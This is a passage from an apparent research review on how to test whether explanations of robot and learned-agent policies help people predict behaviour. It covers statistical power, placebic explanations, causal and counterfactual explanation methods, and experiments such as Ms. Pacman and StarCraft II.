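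The baseline is harder to interpret when language models stand in for participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can get the answer without using the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both people and language models predict first without explanations and then with them. The comparison without explanations is essential for both, because a model that already knows a game may need no help to predict what a sensible player will do.

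Allowing people to answer "I don't know" can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose a test has 20 questions with four options each. Explanation X makes the answer certain for eight questions and doesn't help with the other 12. Explanation Y gives people a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. If everyone must answer every question, people given X get 8 + 12/4 = 11 right on average and people given Y get 14. If people may skip questions and the researcher reports only the accuracy of the answers given, X scores 100% and Y scores 70%. For this reason, Hase and Bansal required people to answer every question.

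Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer, and nothing for a skipped one, makes blind guessing worth zero on average. X then scores 8 and Y scores 14 − 6/3 = 12, whether or not people guess on the questions they can't answer. But the right penalty depends on the job. Someone working beside a heavy robot arm can step back if they don't know where it will go, but may get hurt if they confidently expect the wrong movement. A researcher can require an answer to every question, ask how confident people are, and then calculate scores for several penalties.

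### How many people and how many questions

Suppose each person answers one yes-or-no question, and 50% answer correctly without an explanation and 65% with one. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. With *p*₁ = 0.50 and *p*₂ = 0.65, this is 7.84 × 0.4775/0.0225, or about 167 people per group.

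Few robot experiments are that large. Love and colleagues asked 92 people one prediction question each. Three groups of about 31 people could reliably detect only a gap of about 32 points by the formula, or about 35 points with the more cautious tests usual for small samples. With those tests, the explanation would have to raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 85% to be reliably detected. If it raised the share to 65%, the experiment would probably find no significant difference even though the explanation had an effect.

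Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people, because someone who has misunderstood the robot will get many questions wrong. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, asking *m* questions instead of one multiplies the number of people needed by (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*.

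| Questions per person | People per group if ρ = 0.1 | People per group if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 167 |
| 4 | 55 | 80 |
| 10 | 32 | 62 |
| 20 | 25 | 56 |

Asking each participant ten questions instead of one greatly reduces the number of participants needed, but going from ten to 20 reduces it only a little. Comparing the same people with and without explanations can reduce it more, because it removes differences in general ability. The researcher then has to vary the order of the two conditions and use different questions in each.

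The questions are also a sample, drawn from all the situations the policy might face. Suppose an explanation improves accuracy by 40, 20 and 5 points on three questions and reduces it by 5 points on a fourth, for an average gain of 15 points. Even if thousands of people took the test, so that each of these four figures was exact, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain across all questions of the same kind would run from −16 to 46 points. With 16 questions that varied as much, it would run from about 5 to 25 points.

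A suitable analysis therefore includes both sources of variation:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bx* + person + question + *x* × (extra effect on this question).

*P* is the probability of a correct answer, *x* is 1 with an explanation and 0 without one, and *b* is the average effect of the explanation. The person term accounts for some people being better at such tests, and the question term accounts for some questions being easier. The last term allows the explanation to help more on some questions than on others. An analysis that treats every answer as independent omits these three terms and usually makes the result look too certain.

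Hase and Bansal divided more than 2,100 answers, from only 32 students, among five explanation methods and two kinds of data. Most of their estimates have a margin of error of about nine or ten points. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11.3 points, and a method that compares each case with typical examples raised accuracy on questions about changed inputs by 9.5 points. The other 18 comparisons were not significant. With 20 comparisons, one could expect about one significant result by chance, so even these two results need to be replicated.

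### Goal identification in Ms. Pacman

Towers and colleagues tested explanations of learned policies. They trained neural networks by reinforcement learning to play Ms. Pacman, in which the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the player eat ghosts for a while. The agents had one of four goals:

- Eat dots: one point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: one point for each.
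- Survive: half a point for every time step without losing a life.
- Lose a life: minus half a point for every time step alive.

The 100 participants, recruited online, each answered 16 questions, four for each explanation method. For each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, chose one of the four goals, and rated their confidence. After the four questions on a method, they rated how easy it was to identify the goals and how well the explanations helped them understand.

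One method showed a video of the agent playing from a similar moment in its training. Another used text and a chart to forecast the agent's rewards over the next 40 time steps. A third described the next action in words, and the last showed an importance map of the screen.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Ease (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
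| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Importance map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People did clearly better than that for every goal only with the video, which showed what the agent did next and gave no reasons. Their accuracy with it ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts.

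The reward forecast partly revealed the answer, because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards and anyone who noticed a minus sign could identify it. People got that goal right 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% on the other three, which is little better than guessing.

The description of the next action also had one high score, 46.5% for survival. But people chose survival in 36% of all their answers for this method, so they would have got about 36% of the survival questions right even if their choices had nothing to do with the explanation. With the importance map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks consider different parts of the screen important for the same goal, which would consistently lead people to the wrong answer.

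People were also overconfident. With the next-action description, they were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, but only 28% of those answers were correct. Answers rated "very confident" were correct 20.8% of the time. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only for the video, where accuracy rose from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones.

Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's accuracy and their ratings of the explanations for ease or understanding. This is weak evidence that the ratings are unrelated to understanding, because four questions measure a person's understanding poorly. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, a four-question score has a reliability of only 0.31, and even a perfect measure of understanding would correlate with that score at only about 0.55. Towers and colleagues say they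 would ask more questions per method if they repeated the study.

The comparison between methods doesn't have this problem, because each accuracy figure comes from about 400 answers. People rated their understanding almost equally for the video and the next-action description, at 3.56 and 3.50, but their accuracy differed by 24 points. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that describing the next action worked nearly as well as the video. People also gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings for both ease and understanding, although it had the second-highest accuracy.

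### Empty explanations of pension choices

Giving people an explanation with no useful content is a good way to test their ratings. Shymanski, Brue and Sen ran such a test with 189 people in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). The task was about US Social Security retirement benefits, not a robot or a learned policy. Americans can start these benefits at any age from 62 to 70, and a later start means higher monthly payments. For each invented person, participants saw the earnings-based benefit, age and expected lifespan, and tried to choose the starting age that would pay the most in total. The researchers took the correct answers from an existing online calculator.

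Three groups of 63 people practised on ten cases and saw the correct ages after each one. The first group got nothing more. The second also got placebic explanations, which look like explanations but add no information, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third got useful explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should start later to get higher payments. All three groups then worked through ten new cases without help.

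The average error was 2.52 years with useful explanations, 3.05 with empty ones and 2.87 with none. Useful explanations reduced the error significantly compared with empty ones (by about six months, p = 0.0025), but not compared with none (about four months, p = 0.073). Bonus pay was significantly higher with useful explanations than with either empty ones (p = 0.0075) or none (p = 0.036). The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so it did not distinguish between errors larger than that. The abstract's claim that useful explanations beat both alternatives holds for the bonus but not for the error.

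Satisfaction with the computer assistant was practically the same for useful and empty explanations. Shymanski and colleagues tested whether the two averages were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, and found that they were (p = 0.048). They used this test because the lack of a significant difference might only mean that the sample was too small. For a separate set of questions on whether the explanations had helped, they could show neither a difference nor equivalence.

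Still, people who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.32), as did people who were more satisfied with the practice session (r = −0.39). Satisfaction with the assistant was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). People saw their errors and bonuses during the test, before they filled in the questionnaire, so their ratings may partly reflect how well they knew they had done.

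### When ratings and performance rise together

Boggess and colleagues found much closer agreement between ratings and predictions. They explained learned policies for teams of simulated robots on a grid, where each robot acts on what it can see nearby. Their method combined records of many attempts to identify which tasks must come before others and which tasks may need to. An explanation could be, for example, that two robots can do task C only after task A, and that they may also need task B. The comparison method explained each robot separately and merged the results, without any "may" conditions.

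In the explanation study, 21 people used both methods and answered six prediction questions with each. They got significantly more questions right with the new method on all three kinds of question: when the robots would do a task, why they had not done it, and what they would do next. They also rated the new method higher on all seven scales, including understanding, satisfaction and trust.

One likely reason is that the two methods were very different. The older one left out the links between robots that people needed to answer the questions. Ratings can reflect a gap like that, just as they can reflect the difference between good explanations and deliberately bad ones. The other study by Boggess and colleagues, in which 20 people compared two kinds of summary of a team's behaviour, found a smaller difference in performance. People answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly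 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the old ones. They rated the new summaries significantly higher only on completeness, even though they had learned their scores before giving the ratings.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a positive but weak relationship in a larger sample of 286 people, who answered everyday reasoning questions with advice from a virtual assistant. The researchers wrote the advice and the explanations by hand, so there was no learned policy. Some people got no explanation, and the others got one of seven kinds, including decision trees, similar past cases and statements of what would have changed the advice. A 30-item questionnaire measured how explainable people found the assistant.

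These ratings correlated at 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with the number of correct answers, which accounts for about 2% of the variance in accuracy. Ratings differed between the kinds of explanation, but accuracy did not differ significantly, so the claim by Silva and colleagues that explainability improves performance goes beyond their evidence. People also saw the correct answer and their running total after every question, so those who were doing well may have thought better of the assistant. The study measured how well people answered with the assistant's help, not whether they could predict the assistant.

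### Five weeks with a patrol robot

A short online test can't show how understanding changes as people get used to a robot. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants in a care centre's rehabilitation unit, where a mobile robot patrolled patients' rooms for five weeks. It sent alerts to staff phones if it found someone on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. Staff set its patrol routines in an app, so this was not a study of a learned policy.

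The staff repeatedly answered six multiple-choice questions with five options each, such as what the robot does after a closed-door alarm. They also rated their confidence in each answer and said where they had learned it. The researchers scored both correctness and confidence from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means different things on the two scales, but changes in the scores are comparable.

Nineteen people answered questions both before and after a tutorial. Their felt understanding of the material it covered rose from 0.14 to 0.53, and their tested understanding rose from 0.13 to 0.42. For material it did not cover, felt understanding still rose from 0.16 to 0.41, but tested understanding did not change significantly. It went from 0.24 to 0.30, which is not far above the 0.20 expected from guessing.

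People who spent more hours logged in to the app also felt they understood the robot better, both for things they could have learned from using it (r = 0.62) and for things they could not (r = 0.30). Their tested understanding was barely related to hours of use for things they could have learned (r = 0.10), and was worse with more use for things they could not (r = −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that people had formed plausible but wrong ideas that the robot never corrected. Many gave "I guess it" as the source of answers they felt moderately sure about.

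The size of these effects is uncertain. The correlations come from 67 questionnaires, many from the same people, but the analysis treats them as independent. The fall in tested understanding depends mainly on two questions about how the robot detects a standing person and a closed door, which concern its sensors rather than what it will do. Two other questions, the only ones that measure what people learned from the tutorial, are almost identical as printed. The tutorial result is still convincing because the same people answered immediately before and after the tutorial, and their confidence rose a great deal on questions the tutorial had not helped them answer.

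### When ratings are the right measure

Ratings are the right measure of what people think or feel, such as whether they would bother to read an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend asking about confidence and understanding partly because opinions affect whether people adopt a system. If two formats lead to equally good predictions, it makes sense to use the one people prefer. If people predict better with a format they like less, as they did with the decision tree compared with the simplified text for the highway car, a designer could offer the text first and keep the tree available.

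Measuring how well people feel they understand a robot also matters for safety. A nurse who wrongly feels sure she understands it will probably act on her mistake, while one who knows she doesn't can ask someone. To find people who are wrongly confident, researchers need a confidence rating and a test answer for the same question. They should collect the rating before revealing the score, so that people don't just base their rating on it.

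Participants' opinions are also useful in pilot studies. Several participants told Towers and colleagues that the survey or the explanations had confused them, which the accuracy figures alone could not have shown.

A study that claims an explanation helps people understand a policy should use a prediction test as its main measure, with new cases and a comparison group that gets no explanation. High ratings cannot make up for a failed test. A good test result with poor ratings is more promising than the reverse, because the explanation already contains what people need and the designer can work on making it easier to read.

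## Deriving a causal explanation and choosing its comparison

A prediction test can show that an explanation helped people, but not which part of it helped. To find out whether the causal part did, a researcher first has to establish that the stated reason affected the robot's action, and then compare the explanation with texts that differ in causal content but are similar in other ways, such as length.

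### Why causes might help people predict

Much of the case for causal explanations comes from psychology and philosophy. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another, and drew four main conclusions:

- People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil.
- They expect one or two selected causes, not all of them.
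- Causes explain better than probabilities, and a statistical pattern satisfies people only if they also learn what lies behind it.
- A good explanation depends on what the other person already believes.

Suppose the greeting robot waves at Person A, and Person B asks why. B probably wants to know what set A apart, not that the camera was switched on. Miller's later *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) reports the argument that an explainer should give only the causes that differ between the two cases, because the questioner is missing those. But people often don't say which alternative (the foil) they have in mind. B might mean "why not me?" or "why wave at anyone?", and these questions can have different answers.

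*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks older theories can handle the ones that are. The paper still recommends contrastive explanations for practical reasons, since explaining one event is easier than explaining a whole model.

Another, more direct reason to expect better predictions is that knowing a cause lets people predict what will happen when circumstances change, while knowing a correlation may not. Someone who knew only that the Pong agents' paddle moved with the ball could have predicted ordinary play, but not that the agents' performance would collapse when the opponent's paddle disappeared.

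None of this shows that reading a causal sentence improves a reader's predictions about a robot. Most of Miller's evidence concerns explanations between people, and Miller warns that showing someone a chain of causes is not the same as explaining it, because a layperson may be unable to interpret the chain.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. The researcher takes some variables as given, and each of the others has an equation that calculates it from the variables that influence it. For the greeting robot, the equations are:

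- engagement = *f*(distance, gaze)
- score = confidence × engagement
- action = wave at the highest scorer if that score is above the threshold, and otherwise address nobody in particular.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. Here, distance and gaze influence engagement, engagement and confidence influence the score, and the score influences the action.

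An intervention, written Do(*X* = *x*), sets one variable to a chosen value. The researcher deletes the arrows into *X*, forces its value, and recalculates everything that depends on it (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025, *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*). *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) says that the equations express the effects of interventions, such as what happens to a bottle if someone hits it with a hammer.

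Intervening differs from observing. If a researcher observes that A's engagement is low, A is probably far away or looking elsewhere, but setting it low in the model leaves A's distance and gaze unchanged. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, review explanations by robots using a ladder with three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining means asking what would have happened if something in a past case had been different. This is hard when chance plays a part or when nobody recorded the circumstances. The greeting robot's rule involves no chance, so a researcher who has the recorded inputs can run it again with one value changed.

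### The greeting robot worked through

Suppose the threshold is now 0.3. Person A has a confidence of 0.9 and an engagement of 0.8, for a score of 0.72. Person B has a confidence of 0.8 and an engagement of 0.5, for a score of 0.40. The robot waves at A. These numbers are invented, but Love and colleagues used this method in the university entrance hall.

The program changes one variable at a time and looks for a threshold that separates all values that change the decision from those that preserve it. For example, lowering A's engagement to *e* gives A a score of 0.9*e*, which is below B's 0.40 when *e* is less than 0.44. Below that threshold, the robot waves at B because B's score is also above 0.3.

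| Variable changed | Actual value | Robot waves at B instead if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| A's engagement | 0.8 | below 0.44 |
| A's confidence | 0.9 | below 0.50 |
| B's engagement | 0.5 | above 0.90 |
| B's confidence | 0.8 | (no value is enough) |

The first row gives a reason and a counterfactual statement. The robot waved at A because A's engagement was at least 0.44, and if A's engagement had been below 0.44, the robot would have waved at B. The last row rules out the plausible explanation that the robot passed over B because it had trouble seeing B. Even perfect confidence in detecting B would have raised B's score only to 0.50.

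The explanation changes if the foil is the robot waving at nobody in particular. Both scores would then have to be 0.3 or less, and no single change achieves that. A's engagement would have to fall to 0.33 and B's to about 0.37.

Few visitors know what an engagement of 0.44 looks like, so it helps to intervene on a variable further up the causal graph, such as distance. Suppose engagement is the gaze score divided by the distance in metres, and A is one metre away with a gaze score of 0.8. If A steps back to two metres, A's engagement falls to 0.4 and the robot waves at B. The robot switches from A to B when A is 1.8 metres away, so the explanation can cite a distance, which visitors can check for themselves.

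Love and colleagues turned the results into sentences using prewritten phrases, which loses information. "Because A was looking at me" omits the threshold, so a reader can't tell whether a brief glance would have been enough. The counterfactual statement also holds only for that scene. If B had not been there, the robot would not have waved at someone else when A looked away.

When several variables qualified as reasons, the program picked one at random, so two visitors could get different explanations of similar decisions, one about gaze and the other about detection confidence. The experiment tested the average effect of such reasons, not that of the best one.

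In their later paper, Love and colleagues applied the same method to behaviour trees, which are more complicated hand-written controllers that organise a robot's checks and actions into branches. In one example, a robot that runs memory exercises ends a task after a wrong answer. The reason is that the user's frustration was 0.8, and the counterfactual is that the robot would have repeated the sequence if frustration had been 0.7 or lower.

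### "Because" without an intervention

A robot can print "I waved at A because A was wearing red" without any causal model. Despite its wording, the sentence has causal content only if changing the colour of A's clothes would have changed the action, and readers cannot tell from reading it whether that is so.

This problem matters most for learned policies that write out their reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studied driving policies that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre and then plan a path. In one example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the policy changes lanes after writing that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line allows the change. If those reasons determined the manoeuvre, the car should continue straight when the researchers erase the tree from the image.

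Foutter and colleagues also describe an intervention on the text. If a researcher overwrites the written decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the planned path should turn right. This tests whether the policy uses its own written reasoning, whereas erasing the tree tests whether the explanation names a real cause in the world. A policy that reacts to the tree directly and also writes an accurate explanation could pass the tree test but fail the text test. The tree test matters more to someone who only wants to predict what the car will do.

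Foutter and colleagues point out that a policy's text can be consistent with the scene and the action at every step even if the policy chooses its action by a route that bypasses the text. Checking for consistency is therefore not enough to show that the text caused the action. They also compared a driving model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the planned path even where an annotator judged the written reasoning to be unchanged or worse. The evidence for a link between the quality of the reasoning and the driving was inconclusive.

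Researchers have described similar problems in other robots. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap" for the mismatch between a robot policy's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a test that cuts a robot's reasoning short after each step, forces the robot to act, and measures how far the action is from the one it takes after reasoning in full. A large distance suggests that the action depends on the missing text. The measured dependence was notably low when the robot did no reasoning at all, probably because the underlying model had first learned to act without reasoning. The test can't show that the text gives the right reason, since removing a false reason could also change the action.

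### The action influence model

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain a learned policy by what its actions achieve. Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The model has four actions and nine variables. It works as follows:

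1. A researcher draws a causal graph by hand and labels each arrow with the action that produces the effect. For example, building a supply depot changes the number of depots.
2. As the agent trains, the program records each state, action, reward and next state. From these records it learns an equation for each effect, such as depots = *F*(workers) when the agent builds a depot.
3. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from it to the rewards. More depots allow more units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings.
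4. The program shortens the chain to the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards themselves.
5. To explain why the agent did not take another action, the program calculates a chain for that action as well and keeps only the differences.

In Madumal and colleagues' example, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The agent has one depot, two barracks and 22 units. The program uses its equations to calculate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. Those conditions are the same as the actual ones, except that the agent has three depots instead of one. The printed answer is that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

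That answer leaves out the two depot counts, one and three, which are the most useful information for prediction. Comparing them suggests that the agent will turn to barracks when it has enough depots. Without them, a reader knows the purpose of depots but not when the agent will stop building them.

The method also changes values in a model of how actions affect the game, not in the policy itself, and assumes that the agent acts for the sake of those effects. The neural network learned which actions bring rewards, and may contain nothing that corresponds to the causal chain. The greeting robot's explanation is different in kind, because there the program changes an input and runs the robot's own rule.

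### Responsibility scores

The greeting robot's table contains three valid reasons, and someone has to choose among them. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm, MeanRESP, that ranks such reasons. It is designed mainly for planners that calculate a policy from a known model of rewards and probabilities, but it can also analyse a neural network's inputs.

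The algorithm uses a definition of cause from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In slightly simplified form, a variable *X* is a weak cause of an action if:

- changing *X*, possibly together with a set of other variables *W*, leads to a different action; and
- making the same changes to *W*, or to any part of it, while *X* keeps its actual value leaves the action unchanged.

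*X* can also be a set of variables, and it is an actual cause if no smaller subset of it would be enough. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + |*W*|), where |*W*| is the number of other variables that have to change.

Changing A's engagement alone can change the greeting robot's choice, so its responsibility is 1. B's confidence can change the choice only if B's engagement changes too. If B's engagement were 0.8, B would score 0.64 at its current confidence of 0.8, which is below A's 0.72. Raising B's confidence to 1.0 would then bring its score to 0.80, and the robot would choose B. One other variable had to change, so the responsibility of B's confidence is 1/2.

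MeanRESP also counts how many alternative values change the action. Suppose every variable can range from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and ties go to A. Four of the ten values for A's engagement switch the choice to B, so its score is 0.40. A's confidence also scores 0.40, and B's engagement scores 0.10 because only a value of 1.0 switches the choice. For B's confidence, the algorithm tries it with every value of every other variable and halves the average, which gives about 0.01. An explanation limited to one reason would therefore give A's engagement or A's confidence.

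These scores depend on which alternatives the researcher allows. If people in the hall never had an engagement below 0.3, only two of eight values for A's engagement would switch the choice, and its score would fall to 0.25 even though the robot's rule stayed the same.

For a planner, Nashed and colleagues can also ask what would have happened with different rewards. In one scenario, a robot on a grid received a reward for repairing itself. The analysis identified only one of the four goal rewards as a cause of the robot's next move, because the robot planned to keep collecting the repair reward and never reach some of the goals. Such an explanation could help a designer notice a badly chosen reward. A trained network doesn't expose its rewards as a planner does, so for learned policies the method is mostly limited to causes among the inputs.

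### Where the derivations fail

A causal claim depends on the model used to derive it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation as a fact that is not yet known for certain but would be an actual cause if true. The first part of the same work, also called *Causes and Explanations*, notes that two closely related models can lead to different conclusions about whether one event caused another.

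A wrong graph can therefore produce a false explanation even when the calculation is correct. Suppose a researcher draws a graph of the Pong agent in which the ball controls the agent's paddle. In ordinary play, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the equations would fit the records very well. Those records would therefore hardly test the assumed directions of influence, although Madumal and colleagues say that data can test them. Hiding the opponent's paddle, as Delfosse and colleagues did, reveals the mistake.

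A true explanation can also be useless if it names something people can't observe. One of the greeting robot's reasons was that it lacked confidence in its detection of Person A's skeleton (the body position it had estimated from the camera image). The visitor can't see this confidence value, so they can't use it to predict the next greeting unless the robot displays it. For this reason, Love and colleagues expected distance and gaze to be more helpful than confidence and engagement.

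Explaining a policy through a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it, adds a further risk because the surrogate may be inaccurate. Miller recommends a separate model for explanation and accepts that it may be only approximate. When Madumal and colleagues used their causal models to predict what the agents would do next, the best version was right 94.7% of the time for StarCraft II, 69.7% for Mountain Car and 56.9% for a simulated two-legged walker. Someone who had perfectly learned the Mountain Car model would get about 5.6 out of 8 prediction questions right. A low score in such a test might therefore reflect errors in the surrogate rather than in how it was explained.

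In the later paper, Love and colleagues add that surrogates without explicit causal assumptions may identify a variable as the cause when it is only correlated with the true cause, or describe situations that can't occur. They also note that explanations written by language models are not guaranteed to match the controller's reasoning.

MeanRESP avoids the surrogate by querying the policy itself, but its scores depend on which definition of cause it uses. Nashed and colleagues compared two versions of the definition on four simulated tasks. For a taxi that picks up and drops off passengers, the scores from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.39. One version's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with Shapley values, a common measure of how much each input contributes. An explanation that names only the top few causes could therefore change with the definition, even for the same policy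 and situation.

### Comparisons for a fair test

Suppose people predict the greeting robot's behavior correctly 50% of the time without an explanation and 65% with a causal one. The causal group had more to read, spent longer thinking about the robot, and learned a true and relevant fact. Any of these could have produced the gain, so comparing a causal explanation with no explanation can't show that the causal form was responsible.

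In a better experiment, each group reads a different text about the same decision. In the table, the placebic text, the pattern and the reason are 15 words each, and the last two texts are 28 words each.

| Condition | Text |
|---|---|
| No explanation | I waved at Person A. |
| Placebic | I waved at Person A because A was the person I chose to wave at. |
| Non-causal pattern | I waved at Person A. I usually wave at whoever is standing closest to me. |
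| Reason | I waved at Person A because A was close to me and looking at me. |
| Reason and counterfactual | The same reason, then: If A had been looking away, I would have waved at Person B. |
| Reason and filler | The same reason, then: Person B was standing just to the right of A in the picture. |

Each comparison answers a different question:

- Placebic against no explanation shows the effect of text that merely looks like an explanation. In the pension study, such text satisfied people as much as useful explanations did.
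- The pattern against the placebic text shows the effect of real information.
- The reason against the pattern shows whether naming what made the difference helps more than a true regularity. This is the closest test of Miller's claim about causes and probabilities, although Miller's claim concerns explanations in general and not prediction scores.
- The counterfactual against the filler shows the effect of the counterfactual statement at equal length. Comparing it with the reason alone also includes the burden of reading another sentence.

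If the placebic group scored 52% and the pattern group 60%, only five of the 15 points would come from giving a cause instead of a pattern. The pattern group might score higher than the causal group, because a pattern applies to new scenes while a causal explanation describes one decision.

A researcher could test the effect of causal wording alone by removing "because" and keeping the facts, as in "I waved at Person A. A was close to me and looking at me." Most readers would probably infer the connection anyway, so the effect may well be small. A researcher could also do the reverse, keeping "because" and changing whether the stated reason is a real cause.

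Love and colleagues made some of these comparisons, with one group given no explanation, one given a reason, and one given a reason and a counterfactual statement. In English translation, their example texts for the three groups have 10, 16 and 36 words. A difference between the last two groups could come from the counterfactual statement or from the text being more than twice as long.

Madumal and colleagues compared their causal explanations with no explanation and with texts stating that an action was likely to increase some relevant variable. These texts are a much better comparison than no explanation, but the causal explanations also included the agent's goals, which might help people predict the agent's actions even without a causal chain.

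Nashed and colleagues controlled the wording most closely. Every explanation of a simulated car's action used the same template with "because", whether a causal analysis or a simpler rule of thumb had selected the reasons. But the number of reasons varied. In one example, the rule-of-thumb explanation gave only the car's lane, while the causal explanation added that a collision was two seconds away and that the next lane was empty. People could prefer the longer explanation because it was more complete, regardless of how its reasons were selected.

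*From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared causal and counterfactual explanations in six scenes set in automated homes and offices. In some scenes, the counterfactual explanation proposed a change that would solve the user's problem. In others, nothing the user could change would have helped, and the two explanations differed only in wording. Pooling the scenes would mix a preference for advice with a preference for phrasing.

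Fair comparisons need larger experiments because the differences are smaller. Reliably detecting a rise from 60% to 65% with one question per person takes about 1,470 people per group by the formula used earlier, compared with 167 for a rise from 50% to 65%. With ten questions per person and a correlation of 0.1 between a person's answers, detecting the smaller rise takes about 280 people per group. A researcher who can run only two groups would learn more about causal explanations by comparing the reason with the pattern than by comparing it with nothing.

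## Experiments with simulated agents

Madumal and colleagues made almost exactly this comparison with their StarCraft II agent. Their study is the best evidence from simulated agents that causal explanations help people predict what a learned policy will do. Later researchers have tried other forms of explanation, mostly in games and small grid worlds, but few gave the comparison group an equally informative text without the causal part.

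### Predicting a StarCraft II player

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and put 30 in each of four groups:

- Causal: explanations from the action influence model, which run from an action through its effects to the agent's goals.
- Detailed causal: the same, with a causal graph that also shows the smaller steps within each action.
- Relevant variables: texts stating that an action is likely to increase some relevant quantity.
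- No explanation: the game videos alone.

People first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips, and those in the groups with explanations could ask as many "why?" and "why not?" questions as they liked. Each answer combined a sentence with a picture of part of a graph. For the test, they watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. Four of the clips required a causal chain they had already seen, with different numbers, and the other four required a combination of chains from different clips. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong answer earned none, for a maximum of 16.

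| Group | Mean score (out of 16) | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 56% |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 53% |

The two lowest averages were not the result of people mostly answering "I don't know", although someone who always gave that answer would have scored 8. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for it, the averages fell by 0.1 at most, so hardly anyone had chosen it. The shares in the table come from this stricter scoring. The paper is unclear about whether people chose between two actions or among three, so guessing would have been right either 50% or 33% of the time. If it was 50%, the people without explanations did barely better than chance.

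The causal group scored 2.40 points more than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and 1.97 points more than the relevant-variables group (p = 0.034). These p-values come from the paper's table of comparisons, because its text matches them to the wrong pairs. Each question was worth two points, so the causal group answered about one more question out of eight correctly than the relevant-variables group. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is 0.1 to 3.8 points, which ranges from close to zero to nearly two questions.

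The detailed causal explanations did not do significantly better than no explanation (1.67 points, p = 0.097). They also did not differ significantly from the ordinary causal explanations (0.73 points, p = 0.735), so these results are not evidence that the added detail made the explanations worse. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 2.5 points after correcting for six comparisons. The gap between the causal group and the group without explanations was slightly smaller than that. In experiments with so little power, differences that reach significance tend to be overestimates.

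On five-point scales, people rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variables texts for being satisfying, complete and sufficiently detailed. But their ratings of how well they understood the agent were not significantly higher than with the relevant-variables texts (0.4 points, p = 0.316) or without any explanation (0.3 points, p = 0.497). Trust did not rise significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent was not a trustworthy StarCraft player.

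### Explaining what an action makes possible

People who explain an agent's action often mention what the agent will be able to do next. For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations. They mentioned future actions more often than anything except the agent's actions and features of its situation. The paper therefore proposes "distal" explanations, which add the later action that the current one enables.

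Suppose someone asks why the agent trained a marine instead of building barracks. The older causal explanation is that the agent did so to increase its number of units, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The distal explanation adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and that training a marine will enable it to attack. The number 18 comes from a decision tree that imitates the agent, and a neural network trained on records of past play predicts the attack. The method uses a hand-drawn causal graph to remove any reasons that are not part of a causal chain.

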